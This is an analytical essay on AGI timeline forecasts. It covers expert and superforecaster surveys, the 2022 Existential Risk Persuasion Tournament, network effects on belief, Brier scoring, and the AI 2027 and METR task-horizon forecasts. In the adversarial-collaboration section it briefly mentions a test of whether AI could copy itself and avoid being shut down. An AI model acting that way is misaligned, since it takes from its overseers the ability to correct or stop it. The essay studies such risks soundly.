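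A less demanding definition of AGI can make short timelines look like the majority view. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%.

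This is a small survey by a news outlet, taken a month after Coxon's resignation had put AI on front pages, so it cannot show that opinion has moved that far. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 66% said that AGI was here or at most five years away, and 52.4% said that it would require a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have said both. Some of them may expect a breakthrough soon, but others had probably never considered the two ideas together.

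### Forecasters, economists and company heads

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have predicted accurately in scored tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. Few of them earn their income from AI or met their friends through it, so they are a useful comparison.

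*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey, which used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

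The year 2050 is often quoted as the experts' 50% date for AGI, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives roughly:

chance by 2039 = 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

chance by 2065 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The true 50% date is therefore somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is only approximate, because it multiplies the medians of separate questions.)

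The question also asked what panellists would say, and they might be slow to admit that AGI had arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the institute for asking about panellists' future opinions. A commenter points out that researchers often ask people to predict what others will say because this encourages honest answers.

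Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier year, 2047. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. The median superforecaster expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. On both questions, superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, expected AI to progress at least as fast as the experts did. This is some evidence against the idea that such expectations come from working in AI.

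The institute has also followed the same people over time, which most surveys of AI opinion do not. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity rates 8 and the rise of humans rates 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, bringing it closer to the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed. Most individual estimates changed by less than one point.

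Economists have little to gain from hype about AI, and they don't seem to disagree much with AI specialists about its progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared the views of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Experts disagreed about economic growth and jobs mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

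The company heads who said in early 2026 that AGI was one to four years away expect it much sooner than the surveyed experts do. Their dates fall between 2027 and 2030, which is 12 to 15 years before the AI researchers' HLMI date and at least 20 years before the panel's conditional median. The panel's figures imply a less than 20% chance of AGI by 2030, so the median expert considers these leaders' forecasts unlikely to come true.

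Part of the gap comes from definitions. A chief executive could expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still agree that it will take much longer to beat the best tenth of professionals in every job. But forecasters don't always give later dates for harder targets. HLMI includes physical work, which the panel's AGI does not, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date for HLMI in 2024 than the panel gave for AGI in 2026. Different samples and question formats must have mattered more than the difficulty of the target, so it is risky to treat the leaders' gap as a measure of their bias.

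### Academics, industry staff and safety researchers

A comparison of professional groups should show more directly whether pay is related to belief. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 with machine learning experience. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He did not ask when it would arrive, but respondents rated their agreement with two related statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

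| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Industry staff were slightly less optimistic than academics about existing methods, but also slightly less likely to call AGI too distant to worry about. If income from AI made people believe that AGI was close, industry staff should have been much more optimistic about existing methods than academics. Safety researchers, whose job is to worry about advanced AI, clearly differed from both groups.

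The survey is very weak evidence, however, because it included so few safety researchers. The published percentages suggest about ten if all 111 respondents stated their occupation, but those percentages and the averages in the table fit a smaller group of seven or eight. With seven people, an average of 3.57 means their scores added up to 25. If one of them had answered 1 instead of 5, the average would have been exactly 3.

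There seem to have been only 14 industry respondents. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on the difference between industry and academia is about ±0.7 points, so industry staff in general could easily be more optimistic than academics. The respondents may also have been the wrong people to ask, because an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank works in the industry but gains nothing when people believe that AGI is near.

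Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his study. They could agree because of what safety researchers know, because similar people apply for such a fellowship, or because they spent a summer talking to one another.

Field also concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain opinions go together. For example, experts who think we can always switch AI off also tend to think its risks are overstated. But opinions can go together in this way even if most experts hold views somewhere in between. To show that there are two camps, he would need to find few experts in the middle.

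Later interviews suggest the opposite about industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Most of the current company researchers saw a clear path to AI systems that could do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Former company researchers had mixed views.

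These company researchers are closer than Field's industry engineers to the people critics have in mind, so the interviews are more relevant evidence, though there are few of them. But all four explanations predict the interview results. One former company researcher credited direct experience, saying that people inside the companies had watched one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to overpromise. Others pointed to selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies.

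Field and colleagues found social pressure in both companies and universities. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss AI that improves itself, and participants generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. An academic who raised the same subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that in universities, failing to criticise an idea suggests you don't know enough about it. Conformity could be making company researchers' forecasts of AGI too early and academics' forecasts too late.

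### Is there a type of person who believes it?

Critics often describe people who expect AGI soon as a psychological type, such as lonely young men who think too literally or people who need a substitute for God. Testing this would require measuring personality, religious belief or thinking style and comparing the results with people's timelines. None of the published results from these surveys make that comparison. Field measured which technical terms his respondents knew, and AI Impacts asked its respondents about their work, but neither gave a personality test.

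Without such measurements, the psychological claim depends on impressions of the most visible believers, who are an unusual sample. The effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours admits in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus seem to be "unusually into AI". In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Its staff found the interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviewees are therefore not a representative sample of AI researchers.

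### How the belief spread

In the 1990s a few hundred enthusiasts discussed life extension, mind uploading and superhuman AI on the Extropians mailing list. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 and soon started his own mailing list. In 2006 he began blogging with Hanson, and in 2009 his essays became the basis of LessWrong.

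People from this small world helped start the companies that now lead the field. Shane Legg took part in its online discussions before he co-founded DeepMind. He and Demis Hassabis met one of their first major investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

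Effective altruism developed alongside LessWrong, shared many of its members, and brought in much more money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Four years later the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, whose early investors included wealthy supporters of effective altruism.

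*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal First Monday, examines how this community produces knowledge. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read about AGI on a forum, take career advice from the same community, and join a research programme that it funds. By the time she publishes her own forecast, nearly everyone who has checked her reasoning may share her starting assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that members carry these assumptions into companies, universities and government.

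Their study explains how a belief could spread through a group without much outside criticism, but it does not show that the belief is false. A network of epidemiologists would also have its own conferences, funders and training programmes. What happens to people inside the network who disagree is more important than whether it has these institutions.

This community has been more open to dissent than critics suggest. Hanson belonged to the Extropians list and shared a blog with Yudkowsky, but he argued publicly against him in 2008 and has continued to expect human-level AI much later. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years.

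Scott Alexander, one of the network's best-known writers, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves room for dates after 2045 partly because some smart people outside his circle think AGI could take that long. He also lists reasons he could be wrong, including a shortage of computing power around 2028.

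The word "cult" has fitted some parts of the network better. In 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, a small organisation on the edge of the rationalist movement. She described intense psychological sessions between colleagues and said they had caused her lasting distress. American authorities have linked a handful of people around a blogger known as Ziz to several killings between 2022 and 2025. That group had broken with the main rationalist organisations years earlier, and some of its members protested outside one of those organisations' retreats in 2019.

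These cases suggest that a community that takes extreme ideas seriously can endanger some of the people it attracts. They involve dozens of people at most and are poor evidence about why an engineer at Google or a professor in Toronto expects AGI by 2035.

### Why agreement inside a network counts for less

Even a healthy network provides less evidence than its size suggests, because people who share sources tend to make the same mistakes. Statistical methods can estimate how much less.

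Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is really worth:

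m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 forecasters' errors correlate at 0.5, they are equivalent to about two independent forecasters (100/50.5). Recruiting another thousand people from the same network would hardly help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed two at that correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the original hundred would be equivalent to about nine.

If the errors of the hundred insiders correlate at 0.5, one outsider who is as accurate as each of them, but whose errors are independent of theirs, would add about half as much information as all hundred together. A simple average would lose most of that added information because it would give the outsider only 1/101 of the weight.

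Nobody can calculate how correlated the errors in AGI forecasts are until AGI arrives, but the correlation is probably well above zero. Alexander relies partly on METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, and several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned the same measure. If progress on METR's software tasks turns out to be a poor guide to progress on other work, all of these people will be wrong together, even if they have never met and each judged the graph carefully.

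Sceptics' forecasts can be correlated too, and so can those of respondents to a large survey. If the errors of AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents had a correlation of 0.05, the survey would be about as informative as 20 independent forecasters. Its median of 2042 is less solid than the number of experts suggests, because most of them read the same papers and went through the same disappointments and surprises.

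### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known evidence from outside the network is that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds about AGI after decades of not treating it as an urgent concern. Neither owed his career to LessWrong or effective altruism. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI.

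Hinton used to think AGI was at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". One reason was that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. Another was that GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person has, with far fewer connections than a human brain, which made him suspect that its way of learning was better than the brain's. He also noted that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it almost instantly, which people cannot do.

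The joke is evidence about timing, because a machine had done something Hinton did not expect so soon. The argument about sharing is mainly a reason to think digital minds will eventually surpass ours. It applied equally to the computers of 1990, so it does little to show whether this will take ten years or sixty. Hinton has also made a forecast that was too early. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within about five years.

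Bengio told a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away. He said he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release because he had not expected machines to master language so soon. He had known the arguments about AI's dangers for years without taking them very seriously, and later wrote that it is psychologically hard for researchers to accept that their own work might be harmful.

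Hinton and Bengio both changed their forecasts after particular results, in a direction that neither seems to have wanted. This matches the prediction, in the table at the start, for people responding to evidence. Neither money nor religious hope explains the change well. Hinton left Google at 75 to speak about the danger, Bengio had stayed at a university while other researchers became rich, and both men found the prospect frightening.

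But their forecasts are not fully independent. They have been friends and collaborators for decades, they revised their forecasts within months of each other, and they were reacting to the same few systems. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as about 1.3 independent forecasters under the formula. They also had some connection to the network. David Krueger, who helped conduct the 2025 interviews, was Bengio's doctoral student and worried about advanced AI long before Bengio did.

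As with dramatic resignations, the public hears more about experts who become alarmed than about those who do not. LeCun, who shares a prize with Hinton and Bengio, had the same expertise and saw the same systems, but he did not become alarmed as they did. He still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so readers cannot use the prize to decide who is right.

The converts' forecasts were also less extreme than their warnings suggested. In 2023 Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 to 2043. That range includes 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents gave a year and a half later.

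## The 2022 forecasting tournament and how its forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score Hinton's forecast or the date from the AI Impacts survey, but shorter-range forecasts are easier to judge. In 2022, a tournament asked superforecasters and experts to predict, among many other things, how well AI would soon do on several tests. They submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the excitement that followed could not have influenced them.

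### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round, but her tables list 88 superforecasters.)

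Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and after another round of debate the participants made individual forecasts again. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

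The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written arguments. Accuracy is difficult to reward when a question is about 2100, because nobody can wait for the answer, so for questions about years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Under this method, forecasters also predict what the other participants will say, and they score better the closer those predictions are. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested it on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters who used it were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group that expected no score.

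In a tournament like this one, reciprocal scoring can favor forecasters who know one another. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar reports that this was only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so familiarity may partly explain their scores.

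The experts were not typical of the people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to figures from the full report cited in reader comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament is therefore a better test of the network around AI safety than of engineers at AI companies.

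### Four forecasts about AI

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on difficult tests. Three of the tests were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to medicine; and QuALITY, which tests whether a model has understood a long passage. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

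The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each outcome that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
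| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

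Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident, completely wrong one scores 1, so lower is better. (*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes an older version that adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question but doesn't change who wins.)

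Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 0% to look decisive would raise the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% to be safe would raise it to 0.25.

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

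A Brier score is informative only when averaged over many questions, because a single question can make a forecaster look much better or worse than they are. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005, and the coin-flipper would still have scored 0.25. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

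If the four outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratios in the table could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes were surely not independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and the skills that solve MATH problems also help with the Olympiad. If all four results reflected a single development, the ratio would be somewhere between 2 and 4, which still favours the experts, but only slightly.

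An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, found a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus did best. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts also started too low but improved in the second year, while the superforecasters' forecasts stayed too low. The experiment and the tournament both included the MATH benchmark, so the experiment adds less confirmation than a study of another subject would.

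### Why the superforecasters were too low

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. For AI, this meant the long record of failed predictions, which Hadshar lists among the reasons the tournament's teams gave for doubting that advanced AI would arrive soon. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters saw the recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found it hard to argue with them because he had forgotten that intelligent people still thought this.

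The old record was a sensible place to start, but it is about human-level AI and is little help in predicting next year's scores on a mathematics test. A forecaster can believe that AGI is fifty years away and still expect a benchmark score to keep rising along its recent trend.

The two groups' central guesses were closer than the table suggests. According to the tournament's 2023 report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, those guesses differed little or not at all on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The groups probably differed mostly in how likely they thought surprisingly fast progress was. The experts didn't foresee what happened, but they considered it less unlikely than the other group did.

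### Accuracy on everything else

Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts did far better than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

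According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

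The climate questions make the experts' lead on AI less impressive. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

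In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. This made them more accurate than the generalists on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. One explanation is that AI specialists understood their subject better than climate specialists understood theirs. Another is that people who study a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to progress quickly during those three years. The optimistic forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala collected from earlier decades did not come true.

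The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it did not. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with each of their estimates of various long-term risks, and people who feared extinction did as well as people who dismissed it. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and views of risk are unrelated, because most of the questions were not about AI and the participants' scores were close together. But neither side can cite its overall record in the tournament as a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100 over the other side's.

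### Months of argument and almost no persuasion

The tournament paid people to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind about the long-term risks. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when they don't risk an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried others were.

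That suspicion is reasonable, but the first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans, and doesn't expect it to do so within two years, should give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. Any embarrassing score was also just as far off for the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial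 collaboration on AI risk*.

The two groups read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their estimates.

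Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute expects the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

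Both groups thought advanced AI was very likely to arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups still thought AI was fairly likely to do great harm within the next thousand years, with the worried group putting the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

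Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and it gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the results suggested that anyone predicting something unprecedented needs a long argument because they can't point to a past example. Another thought this was probably true, but found it very telling that the argument had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records who had little to lose by changing their minds. Both are right, but a long argument is still more likely than a short one to contain a mistake.

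For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity or a sensible response to well-informed colleagues, and we can't tell which from this finding.

The two groups' medians remained more than a hundredfold apart after they had seen the same evidence and discussed it for dozens of hours, which casts some doubt on the claim that people on either side simply follow the evidence. They disagreed about catastrophe, however, and people could argue about a near date for AGI more productively because they can check some of the steps along the way. After reading the tournament's results, Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the probability of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, and joked that this was the lowest his brain would go.

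### Forecasts for 2025

Few people in the tournament expected AGI within a decade, but many respondents to a later survey did. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers around the end of 2024 to predict where AI would be a year later, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Most respondents were early in their careers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the respondents' forecasts with what happened.

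| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
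| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the second came from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Those questions were easier for people who answered late.

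The median forecaster was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high about SWE-bench Verified, and too low about OSWorld and Cybench. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risks to "high", which it did. Their largest mistake was to predict too little revenue, whereas critics of AI hype would expect them to predict too much. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, and even someone who had known the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion and tripled it would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

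They did expect the public to care much more about AI than it did, perhaps because people who think about a subject all day overestimate how much others think about it.

These results count against the idea that people with short timelines inflate every prediction, because their forecasts were more often too low than too high. This evidence has limits, though. AI Digest recruited its own readers, and Epoch AI wrote its review together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 forecast. The survey also had no group of confirmed sceptics for comparison, and 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Respondents who expected it after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

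The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its regular panel was substantially underestimating progress. This judgement is provisional because most of the panel's forecasts are for future years. The panel's superforecasters now expect AI to handle long software tasks sooner than the experts do, so they seem to have learned from the 2022 tournament.

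### From benchmarks to AGI

Between 2021 and 2025, people who expected faster progress than the consensus usually forecast benchmark results more accurately. This should raise their credibility about next year's benchmarks by a fair amount, but about AGI by a smaller amount, because two people can agree about every benchmark and still give very different dates for AGI.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, disagree about when AGI will arrive. Lifland expected it around 2031 when they compared views, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI explains that a crucial difference between them is how much they think we can infer about progress towards HLMI from benchmark scores. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. If Erdil is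 right, a model could score far above the human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their jobs. Even perfect forecasts of the score would therefore not settle their disagreement.

Revenue is a closer measure of progress toward AGI than test scores, since customers pay for work they find useful. It grew about 4.8 times in a year, which is some evidence that the gains were not confined to tests. But a product can earn $30 billion a year and still be far from doing most of the work people do.

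The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the result will favour the superforecasters by about 10 to 1 over anyone who was 90% sure it would.

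## AI 2027: a forecast built on measured trends, and its revisions

*AI 2027* (2025) presents the case for expecting AGI soon as a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, wrote it with four others, including the superforecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. The group also published the calculations behind its dates, so critics have been able to check them.

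The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their 50% dates were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

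AI 2027 argues that if AI systems keep completing longer and longer programming tasks, they will eventually do everything a company's best programmers can do. The company can then run huge numbers of them to speed up AI research, which produces AI that is better than human researchers, and soon afterwards AI that is better than people at everything. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives only about nine months after the superhuman programmer. The forecasters had good measurements of task length but almost none of how much AI would speed up research.

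### METR's time horizon

METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

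METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it had doubled faster, and recent estimates are close to four months. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any longer horizon is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every four months, AI would reach a month-long horizon in about 15 months, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would take about 27 months, until May 2028. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was six hours, these dates would be only one doubling later, which is four to seven months.

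An employee who failed at half of all month-long projects would not last long, so the 50% bar is a low one. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord which found that the 80% horizon is roughly four times shorter. If METR's curve has that slope, it reduces to a simple rule:

odds of success = 50% horizon / task length

By this rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon would have odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of completing a three-hour task. It would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes, and about a 7% chance on month-long tasks, though the rule is least reliable at these extremes. An 80% horizon of one month would take two more doublings than a 50% horizon of the same length, which moves the dates to January 2028 and the middle of 2029.

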